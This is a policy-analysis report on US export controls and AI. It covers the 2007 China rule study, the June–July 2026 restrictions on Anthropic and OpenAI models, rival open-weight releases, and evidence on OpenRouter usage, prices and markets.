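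In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the dropped categories to estimate what would have happened without the rule. Using Chinese customs records, company surveys and patent filings from 2000 to 2013, they compared firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled categories before 2007 with firms that had imported some of the 18 dropped categories but none of the 59. If patenting grew more in the first group after 2007, they attributed the difference to the rule.

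| Outcome for firms that had imported controlled goods | Estimated effect of the rule |
|---|---|
| Value of controlled goods imported from the US | −89.5% |
| Value of controlled goods imported from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research and development spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to controlled goods | +65.1% |
| Inventors named on patent applications | +30.4% |

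Firms that lost access to the controlled goods could not simply buy them from another country, and they did more research. Their sales still fell by 3.4 per cent and their capital by 5.7 per cent. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods filed 361 per cent more related patent applications, but from a very low base, so the increase was only 0.07 applications per firm per year. Liu and colleagues had to identify the suppliers from 2014 tax records, so some may have started supplying these customers only after the rule took effect.

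The estimates for imports are more secure than those for innovation. When the researchers matched each affected firm with a similar unaffected one, the rise in patents remained statistically significant but the rise in research spending did not. Several of the innovation results also lost significance under another method with a much smaller sample. The choice of goods also complicates the comparison, because BIS kept controls on those with the most military value. If the Chinese government was already funding the same technologies, patenting in them would have grown faster even without the American rule. Private firms accounted for most of the response, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

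Stout takes the study as a sign that export controls at best delay rivals. That seems fair, but patents don't show how soon Chinese firms had working substitutes, so we can't tell from the study how long the rule delayed them.

The study is harder to apply to AI models. Chinese firms had to replace physical goods that nobody could copy, and their extra patenting continued for at least six years. A company that loses an American model can download another the same day, so it has less reason to do its own research. Chinese companies would also lose less from restrictions on American models than they did from the 2007 rule, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China. Those that secretly train on the models' outputs would still lose something, but the companies most like the importers in the study are customers in places such as Japan.

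More patents also don't mean more open publication, because an inventor who gets a patent has to disclose the invention but can stop others from using it without permission. The study therefore suggests that controls can strengthen foreign rivals, but not that those rivals will give their technology away.

### Whether chip controls led to open models

Stout recounts that Dean Ball has called China's open-weight strategy partly "an unintended byproduct of US export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser go further, arguing that three years of tightening chip restrictions failed to open a lasting gap between American and Chinese AI, and may have narrowed the gap by pushing China to build cheaper models and give them away.

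This argument combines two effects of scarce chips. A developer with few chips has a strong reason to find ways to train and run models with less computing power. It may also publish its weights because, like Moonshot with Kimi K3, it can't serve all its customers itself. Greater efficiency alone doesn't lead to openness, since a developer could keep an efficient model closed and earn a larger profit on each request.

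Chip shortages are at most part of the reason developers release open weights. Baidu faced the same American controls as other Chinese developers and at first kept its flagship models closed, while Meta published Llama even though its chip purchases weren't restricted. The shortage probably made publishing more attractive to companies that already had other reasons to do it, such as winning users abroad.

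There is also evidence that the controls slowed Chinese developers. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Smugglers would have little reason to take that risk if Chinese chips were as good. In July 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand to build Kimi K3. If he was right, a leading Chinese developer got around the controls but still depended on the chips they covered. The slower progress of Chinese models in late 2026 is also consistent with a shortage of computing power.

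China's own policy causes some of the chip shortage. After Washington allowed limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying it, even though it was better than the domestic chips they could get. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the aim was to increase demand for Chinese chips. One therefore can't attribute every delay at a Chinese developer to American policy.

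The controls may have made Chinese developers both more efficient and slower. Suppose the controls leave a developer with a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and the shortage leads its engineers to get twice as much from each chip. The developer can then do half as much as it could have without the controls. Someone who saw only the efficiency gain might wrongly conclude that the controls had helped the developer. A narrowing gap between American and Chinese models doesn't show that the controls helped either, because the gap might have narrowed faster if China had been able to buy all the chips it wanted.

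Suppliers can refuse access to both chips and hosted models, but customers can replace a hosted model much faster because replacing chips takes years and expensive factories. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 just after the June order against Anthropic, so it must have trained the model before the order. The order therefore gave Z.ai a better sales pitch but did not lead it to create the model. The chip controls, by contrast, have had years to change how Chinese companies build their models.

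### The precedents in *The Open-Weight Paradox*

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, April 2026) argues against relying on limits on open weights. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, writes that export controls work reasonably well on physical goods that officials can trace, but that encryption controls failed because people could copy the code. Gomes expects limits on open weights to fail for the same reason, since weights are also files. Gomes also thinks such limits push people towards unsupervised models unless governments also provide a monitored alternative, and proposes building safeguards into chips, with international oversight.

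The comparison is sound for weights that are already public, but it simplifies what happened to encryption. The controls weakened the products that American companies could sell abroad, which gave Brokat an opening. They failed to keep strong encryption away from foreigners, partly because people could copy code and foreign companies could write their own. Commercial lobbying, Congress and the courts also helped end the controls. Gomes covers this in a short passage that relies on one earlier history, and doesn't discuss how long the controls lasted or what they cost American sellers.

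The history is also a poorer guide to closed models, because their developers can switch them off. The encryption precedent is therefore a better argument against trying to recall published weights than against limiting the sale of closed models. Gomes does distinguish hosted access from open weights, and concedes that restrictions can sometimes reduce real risks.

Gomes is more optimistic about controls on physical goods than the China Rule study justifies. The 2007 rule cut imports, but it may also have encouraged research that would eventually make them unnecessary. Gomes doesn't mention the study, but does cite a programme that BIS created with the rule, under which approved Chinese companies could buy controlled goods without a licence for each purchase. Gomes treats the programme as a precedent for giving access to those who accept monitoring. According to Liu and colleagues, however,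 its requirements were so strict that most Chinese firms could not meet them. A list of approved users for an AI model could have the same problem, and if few customers qualified, the developer would lose almost as much revenue as under a ban.

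## The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models in June and July 2026

For 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic's customers could not use its newest model, and near the end of that period OpenAI held back its own at the government's request. Both models were on general sale by 9 July. These weeks are the closest available test of what happens when American frontier models leave the market. But the test was short, and Z.ai released a strong Chinese open-weight model at almost the same time.

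### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The law firm Spencer Fane says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company had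 no reliable way to check nationalities that quickly, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It kept all its other models on sale, as it told customers that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so officials had reason to worry that a bypass might give any Fable customer Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that this bypass did not. It tried the same tasks on older and weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that they could do what the researchers had made Fable do. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result. But if Anthropic was right, the order did not keep the abilities in the Amazon report away from foreigners,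 who could get them from Kimi.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had similar abilities and remained unrestricted (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026, from Rep. Liccardo's office).

### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on the regulation on foreign military-intelligence users and on the power over emerging technology in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), finds that what was publicly known about the models' hacking abilities gives some factual support for a risk that such users would get the models. But it calls a licence requirement for every foreigner worldwide unprecedented. The order conflicts with the 2014 opinion on online software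 and with two earlier opinions, from 2009 and 2011. All three were still on the BIS website.

Reporters who saw the letter described its reasoning differently. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, based on Reuters reporting, says he warned of an unacceptable risk of diversion. He most likely named a danger without giving evidence for it. Anthropic also complained that the letter contained no specific details.

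Commerce has sent letters of this kind fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, often before publishing a broader rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The House members also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice steps in the 2018 act. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that such letters did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision was based on the government's own assessment of the risks, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models.

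### How Anthropic got its models back

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he let approved organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure in the United States use Mythos 5. He included their foreign employees and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, which ordinary customers used, stayed offline at first. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale on 1 July.

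Anthropic made concessions in the meantime. It trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also refuses harmless programming requests more often, so Fable was slightly more restrictive when it returned to customers. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its strongest models and to supply staff and computing capacity for joint research.

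Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* notes that Lutnick gave no criteria for restoring them, and that the companies relying on the models had no say at any stage. The withdrawal of the controls left little for a judge to decide in the lawsuit that one of those companies, Legion LegalTech, had filed a week earlier. Commerce can still argue in future that access to a hosted model is an export.

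### OpenAI's preview and the choice of early users

On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to The Information. The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

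On 26 June OpenAI released the three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna, to about 20 companies. It had been discussing the model with officials for a month and knew that it might have to stagger the release. But it hadn't expected officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, Altman called the change "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone that day. General sale began on 9 July, so the request delayed it by 13 days.

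OpenAI publicly described the arrangement as voluntary. The company wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shared its partners' participation with the government. Altman was blunter in a memo to staff, writing that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI said it agreed because this was the quickest route to a broad release, and that it did not want such a process to become the default.

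CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions belong entirely to the companies (Axios' *Scoop* (2026) carries both accounts). Executive Order 14409 did not, in fact, oblige OpenAI to wait. But Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path. OpenAI would already have known this, having just seen Anthropic lose its best model in an evening.

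In mid-July the Trump administration reportedly went further by deciding which organisations could have the newest models early. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, cites two people for this claim. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen these users themselves, through Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar Daybreak programme. According to one source, Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws, would put the White House in charge of choosing them. The White House again said it did not approve releases.

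There is good evidence that officials selected users in June, including Lutnick's list of approved Mythos users and Altman's memo. The claim that they would also do so for future models comes from unnamed sources and predates the framework the administration presented in August. If the claim is true, a developer's revenue during a preview depends partly on which customers officials choose. They might choose a power company that buys little over a bank that would buy a great deal.

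### How rivals responded

Graylin and Rosenwasser describe three releases by other developers as deliberate responses to the order against Anthropic. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model a day later. The Japanese developer Sakana then offered its Fugu Ultra model. Graylin and Rosenwasser give no evidence about when the three developers began work or chose their release dates.

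Z.ai had almost certainly planned its release already. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 am on 13 June, Beijing time, and GLM-5.2 was available to subscribers of Z.ai's coding service that day. The model's 753 billion weights became downloadable on 16 June, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026). *GLM 5.2 Just Launched*, a launch-day post on the technical blog Codersera, says that Z.ai had promised the weights for the following week and had released its previous model, GLM-5.1, in the same order in March. Z.ai might still have brought the launch forward by a day or two when it heard the news.

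The description published with the weights promises "technical access without borders", according to SemiAnalysis. Z.ai could have written this marketing quickly, and it could expect an audience for it. Chang reported in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model* that high prices and the ban were both pushing customers away from the top American models.

It is harder to tell whether the order caused the release of Rio's model. The city built it on Alibaba's Qwen, which saved most of the work, and a small team can adapt an existing model in days. But if the order caused the release, the city government must have trained, checked and approved the model over one weekend. It seems more likely that the model was nearly ready and that the order made it easier to promote. Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", which does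 look like a response to the order. But a hosted Japanese service could make the same promise, so the slogan is weak evidence of demand for open weights.

Z.ai's conduct bears more directly on the claim that foreign developers will stop publishing weights when American sellers are held back. On 16 June, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 even though it already had a paid product running and Fable 5 was off the market indefinitely. This counts somewhat against the claim, but three days was little time to rethink a strategy, and breaking a public promise about the weights would have damaged goodwill towards Z.ai just as it was advertising openness. In an assessment completed on 8 July, three weeks after the weights became available worldwide, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

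### What customers could use instead

The dates matter because the restrictions and the rival releases overlapped.

| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | On general sale | Glasswing partners | Not released | Not released |
| 13 to 15 June | Withdrawn | Withdrawn | Not released | Z.ai's subscribers |
| 16 to 25 June | Withdrawn | Withdrawn | Not released | Anyone, by download |
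| 26 to 30 June | Withdrawn | Approved US organisations | About 20 companies at first | Anyone, by download |
| 1 to 8 July | On general sale | Approved US organisations, with talks on adding others | Limited preview | Anyone, by download |
| From 9 July | On general sale | As before | On general sale | Anyone, by download |

Customers who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could most easily switch to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, by changing a setting and keeping the same supplier and contract. Anthropic uses Opus 4.8 as the fallback when Fable's filters block a request. Fable customers could also switch to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous model, and customers waiting for GPT-5.6 could keep using it. All of these options kept the customers' spending with American companies.

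Until Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, customers could use the model only through Z.ai's own service, so switching to it would have meant replacing an American host with a Chinese one. A day after the release, Willison found nine companies offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Customers could then use it without buying hardware for a 1.5-terabyte file, and could change hosts if one stopped offering it. GLM-5.2 was an attractive substitute for some work. It ranked second to Fable 5 on a web development leaderboard, so it was the highest-ranked model there that anyone could use while Fable 5 was unavailable.

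OpenAI's preview may also have helped open models because the request covered the cheap versions of GPT-5.6 as well as the strongest. Most of the nine hosts charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2. At those prices, summarizing a 20,000-token contract in 2,000 tokens costs 3.7 cents, compared with 16 cents for GPT-5.5 and 3.2 cents for Luna, the cheapest version of GPT-5.6. For 13 days, OpenAI could offer Luna, its closest model to GLM-5.2 in price, only to approved customers. Officials were worried about hacking, but Luna was the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 versions.

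### Evidence of customers switching

The usage figures from these weeks don't show how many customers switched. Gordon reported on 16 June that the four most-used models on OpenRouter the previous week were all Chinese, from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi. The order arrived on the Friday evening of that week, so the ranking mostly reflects usage before the order. It is a useful baseline, because it means a high Chinese share later in June would not by itself be evidence that the order had an effect.

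Download counts for GLM-5.2 are hard to attribute to the ban for a different reason. The files appeared on Hugging Face on 16 June, so there is no earlier period to compare, and people would have downloaded a leading new model in large numbers whether or not Fable 5 was on sale. The rise in Z.ai's shares is also hard to attribute to the ban, because investors learned of the model and the ban within days of each other. The shares closed up about 33 per cent on 15 June, before the weights were out (The Next Web's *Zhipu shares jump* (2026)).

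A better measurement would record what Fable 5's customers used the next week. Even that sample would be small, because Fable 5 had been on sale for little more than three days. Few companies can have built anything important on it in that time, which is a reason to expect less switching than after the loss of an established model.

Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued the US government to regain access to Fable 5. It told a federal court that the model was "integral to building and operating its platform" and that Legion had a contractual right to use it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The company described the harm as immediate, irreparable and existential, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports. A company has to show irreparable harm to get a court to suspend an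 order quickly, so strong language is to be expected. Still, Legion paid for a lawsuit when it could have switched to Opus 4.8 by changing a setting or downloaded GLM-5.2 for free, which suggests that at least one customer found neither good enough.

Other firms and officials mostly described what they might do. Japan suggested that it could turn to OpenAI, another American seller, ten days before OpenAI limited its own release. The American defence contractor Palantir advised its customers abroad to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Neither example is a signed contract. Dean Ball told Axios that the order made nonsense of a government programme to sell allies complete AI systems, including American models (Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026)). A foreign ministry considering such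 a system now has to consider what happens if Washington switches off the model inside it, but it would take months to decide.

### What a three-week reversal can show

The episode shows that the US government can cut off worldwide access to a hosted frontier model in an evening, on uncertain legal authority, and that the developer will comply. It also shows that officials can change their minds quickly when a company negotiates and makes concessions.

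The June and July 2026 restrictions are a poor test of whether a sales ban leads developers to publish. In the invented example of a model that earns $100 million a month for six months, losing every sale for 18 days costs about $60 million. The developer would still do better to wait unless publishing the weights was worth more than $540 million. A foreign rival that publishes its weights also had little to gain from withholding them. If it earned $40 million a month from closed sales while the American models were unavailable, and $20 million a month from publishing, withholding its weights for 18 days would have brought in an extra $12 million. It could lose that much if programmers settled on another model in the meantime.

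However, nobody knew on 12 June that the ban would last 18 days. Lutnick had imposed it "until further notice", and FutureSearch's median forecast for Fable 5's return was three weeks later than the actual date, with a small chance that the ban would last into 2027. Companies' actions in June are therefore evidence of how they respond to a ban they expect to last for weeks and fear might last for months. There were also signs that the ban would be short, which gave developers with political allies a good reason to wait. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that by the end of June David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, was publicly warning against restricting American models.

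Some effects of a lasting restriction could not have appeared in three weeks, whatever people expected. Large customers take longer than that to replace a supplier. Rivals had already built the models they released in June, so a decision to keep the next one closed, or to spend less on it, would show up months later. Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote on 1 July, the day Fable 5 returned, that the loss of trust among foreign users would be difficult to repair. They may be right, but nobody yet knew how many customers would come back.

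Lifting the controls didn't restore the market of early June, because customers know the Commerce Department can reimpose them. If usage of open-weight models rose later in the summer, part of the cause might be fear of another ban rather than the absence of Fable 5 during the first one. A short ban could therefore have larger effects than its length suggests.

During a long ban, the older American models would also become worse substitutes. In June, Gordon rated DeepSeek's newest model about equal to Claude Opus 4.6, two versions behind the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic's customers could still use. If the government had kept every later Claude model off the market for a year, free models would probably have passed Opus 4.8, giving customers who stayed with Anthropic in June a reason to leave.

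## Usage, prices and share prices

A restricted developer gives up little revenue by publishing its weights if most customers already use free models rather than pay for one. Open-weight models now handle most of the traffic on the routing service OpenRouter, which makes this look likely. But Anthropic's quarterly sales have also grown about twelvefold in a year.

### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is the main public source on which models programmers use, because it publishes how many tokens each model on its platform handles. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens from December 2025 to November 2026. Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31 per cent in the first week of December 2025 to 78 per cent in the week of 23 November 2026. Seven of the ten largest open-weight developers on the platform are Chinese, and those seven account for 83 per cent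 of open-weight tokens, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese article about the figures. If their share was the same in late November, their models handled about 65 per cent of all OpenRouter tokens at that time.

Other figures for the Chinese share use different denominators. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives 111 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19 trillion for American ones, out of a total of 210 trillion, in the week to 22 November. The two national totals appear to cover only the nine most-used models, six of them Chinese. Chinese models therefore had at least 53 per cent of all traffic and American models at least 9 per cent, while models outside the top nine had the other 38 per cent. The two national totals alone would give a Chinese share of 85 per cent.

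Counting only the top models also makes trends hard to read. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives an American total of 21.8 trillion tokens for the week of 7 September and a lower total for late November, although total traffic grew by two-thirds in between. This may not mean that customers used American models less, because when an American model slips from ninth place to tenth, all of that model's tokens drop out of the American total.

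| Period | Models counted | Share of what | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week of 20 January 2025 | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | All OpenRouter tokens | 64% |
| Week of 19 January 2026 | Same | Same | 62% |
| Week of 20 July 2026 | Same | Same | 23% |
| July 2026 | Chinese models | OpenRouter tokens used by US companies | About 58% |
| Week to 22 November 2026 | Chinese models in the top nine | All OpenRouter tokens | 53% |
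| Week of 23 November 2026 | Open-weight models from all countries | All OpenRouter tokens | 78% |

The January and July figures come from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, in which Marco Taboga of the Bank of Italy estimates weekly traffic from OpenRouter's data. Closed models from the four American developers lost most of their share in six months, but customers did not use them less. Their weekly traffic grew nearly fortyfold, from 0.34 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 13.2 trillion in July 2026. Closed models seem to have lost little share since July. They handled 22 per cent of tokens in late November, although that figure covers all developers, not just those four.

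The figure for US companies comes from 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, a chart on a Chinese financial news site. Chinese models handled less than 10 per cent of these companies' tokens in early 2025 and overtook American models in March 2026, so the June order against Anthropic did not start the shift. The order may have added to it, since the Chinese share briefly reached 63 per cent in the first week of July, while GPT-5.6 was still in limited preview. But one high week is weak evidence of an effect, because the share had already been rising for months.

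### Why tokens are a poor measure of lost sales

OpenRouter's customers are an unusual group, because its main attraction is how easily they can change models. Its figures leave out everyone who buys directly from a developer or through a cloud company, and everyone who uses a consumer app. They also miss some open-weight use, such as a company running Qwen on its own machines.

Token counts also give a lot of weight to software agents, which call a model many times to carry out a task. An agent usually sends its earlier instructions and files back to the model at every step. Sending a 100,000-token file 50 times for one task counts as 5 million tokens. In October, the average request from an agent on OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. By November, agents sent 79 per cent of tokens but accounted for 54 per cent of spending.

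Much of this repeated text is cheap because a host can store text that a model has already processed and charge less when the customer sends it again. On OpenRouter, new input costs nearly 8 times as much as stored input, and output costs 28 times as much as stored input. A customer can therefore use far more tokens without paying much more.

From early January to late November, the average price of paid tokens on OpenRouter fell from 88 cents per million to 14 cents. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenRouter attributes 33 per cent of the fall to reuse of stored text, 28 per cent (about 21 cents) to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models, and 16 per cent to a growing proportion of input tokens, which are cheaper than output tokens.

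OpenRouter's figures allow a rough estimate of what closed developers have lost on the platform. In late November its customers sent about 250 trillion tokens a week. At 14 cents per million, they spent about $35 million, or somewhat less, because some tokens are free. According to OpenRouter, nearly three-quarters of the spending went to closed models, or about $26 million for 55 trillion tokens. The remaining $9 million went to open-weight models, for 195 trillion tokens. Tokens from closed models therefore cost about ten times as much as tokens from open-weight models.

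Sending all the open-weight traffic to closed models at their average price would have cost customers about $90 million a week. Closed developers can't have lost nearly that much. Many customers would not have bought those tokens at ten times the price, and some tried the work only because free models made it cheap enough.

Spending on closed models also grew quickly. Total spending on OpenRouter rose 8.4-fold between early January and late November. Even if closed models had accounted for all spending in January, their three-quarters share in November would still be about six times that amount. Spending growth may be slowing, since OpenRouter notes that weekly spending has not kept up with token use since early October.

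Download counts are an even worse measure of sales. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on the leading site for open models over the past year, according to the House report on Chinese AI summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A company's servers may download the same file hundreds of times, or download it once and use it for millions of requests. By 2024, Meta was reporting nearly 350 million downloads of Llama, but it never had close to that many corporate users.

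More than 150,000 models are based on Qwen, which shows that programmers know how to work with Chinese models. This makes switching easier if American models become unavailable. The number of Qwen-based models is also a poor measure of lost sales, however.

### What closed developers earn

*Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (MarketWatch, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 1,127 per cent on a year earlier. That is about $1.3 billion a week, more than 35 times what OpenRouter's customers were spending on all models in late November. Even large changes on OpenRouter could therefore be too small to notice in Anthropic's accounts.

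AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year, so Anthropic's revenue was higher from July to September than in the whole first half. Chinese models already handled most of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter in those months. Anthropic's growth would be very hard to explain if free models were simply replacing closed ones.

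*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's quarterly revenue rose by about 47 per cent in the third quarter, after rising by about 144 per cent in the second. Anthropic also went from an operating profit to an operating loss, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing. A company that has to rent computing at short notice usually has plenty of customers. Free models may still have taken some sales from Anthropic, but lost sales would not appear in its accounts.

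### How large the price difference is

Taboga cites a study of data from May to September 2025, when closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models cost $0.23. Closed models were therefore about eight times as expensive, although the researchers give the ratio as six. Open models reached about 90 per cent of closed models' performance, yet closed models still handled about 80 per cent of tokens. The researchers estimated that moving more work to open models could save the world economy about $25 billion a year.

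Prices vary widely between models, which averages don't show. DeepSeek's R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens in January 2025, while OpenAI's o1-preview, the nearest closed model for reasoning tasks, cost $60. Kimi K3 launched in July 2026 at $15, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol and more than three times that of GLM-5.2.

Prices per token can also be misleading, because some models use many more tokens than others to reach the same answer. Taboga therefore compares the cost of running each model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a set of tests in reasoning, coding and general knowledge.

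| Model | Weights | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open, with the files due later | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

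Kimi K3 used about 130 million output tokens on the test, roughly twice the median for other models. It cost 29 per cent less to test than GPT-5.6 Sol, a much smaller difference than the one between their token prices, and it ran at less than half the speed. Grok 4.5, a closed model from xAI, was cheaper to test than either open model, so a customer who only wants to save money doesn't necessarily need open weights.

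Moonshot's price for Kimi K3 also shows that a Chinese developer with a strong enough model can ask close to American prices even while American models are available, at least until other hosts can run the model from its published weights.

### Bond yields around model releases

Investors trade on how they expect AI to affect the economy, so market prices may give some evidence of whether open and closed models affect it differently. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, by the Columbia economist Daniel Björkegren, looks mainly at US government bonds. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets at its current price. Long-term yields tend to rise when people expect faster growth or want to borrow more.

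An earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term yields fell around major AI releases, nearly all of them closed. The falls totaled about 1.5 percentage points over 2023 and 2024. Björkegren added open releases from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, Google and OpenAI, for a total of 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. Björkegren tracked yields from 15 trading days before each announcement to 15 days after it.

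Many of these windows overlap, so the study estimates the effects of open and closed releases together:

change in yield on day t = Σ α_s + Σ β_s + μ + ε_t

Here α_s is the usual change s days after an open release, β_s is the same for a closed release, μ is the average daily trend and ε_t is everything else. For a day three days after an open release and six days before a closed one, the equation adds α₃ and β₋₆ to the trend. The sum of the α values from day −15 to day 15 is the total change around an open release.

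The yield on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones, relative to the trend. The gap between the two was 27 to 30 basis points, and one that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if openness made no difference. For all releases combined, the effect was close to zero. Inflation-protected bonds showed the same pattern, with a smaller gap of 15 to 18 basis points.

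Björkegren found that the difference remained with windows of 5 or 30 days and with controls for other news. No single release explained it, and neither did the models' test scores, their distance from the frontier or whether open models came from China. The evidence for a rise around open releases was weaker than the evidence for a fall around closed ones, and in some tests the rise was hard to tell from the ordinary trend.

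The main weakness is the small amount of data. The 47 windows total 1,457 trading days, about twice as many as the whole period, so a typical day falls into two windows. The method handles this overlap only if the effects of different releases can be added together. It also assumes that developers choose release dates for reasons unrelated to anything else that moves bonds. Bond yields depend on inflation, central banks and government borrowing, so a few releases that happened to coincide with news about these could greatly affect the results.

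Even if the result is right, its meaning is unclear. Open models might lead many more companies to borrow money for their own AI systems, which would push yields up. Investors might also expect open models to bring faster growth, or more danger. Share prices would be better evidence of whether open models take sales from closed ones, but the study's share price estimates are too imprecise to tell. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon did worse around open releases than around closed ones. When the study includes every release, the difference turns slightly positive for Google and Amazon. The sample also leaves out Moonshot and Z.ai, whose models became much more important in 2026.

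### Share prices after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Taboga compares how markets reacted to two strong Chinese models. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but prices moved mainly between the close of trading on Friday 24 January and the close on Monday 27 January. For Kimi K3, which Moonshot unveiled on 16 July 2026, Taboga measures price changes from the close on 15 July to the close on 17 July. Anthropic and OpenAI had no listed shares at the time, so Taboga uses futures on their expected value, which traded on cryptocurrency exchanges.

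| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| OpenAI futures | No data | −5.0% |
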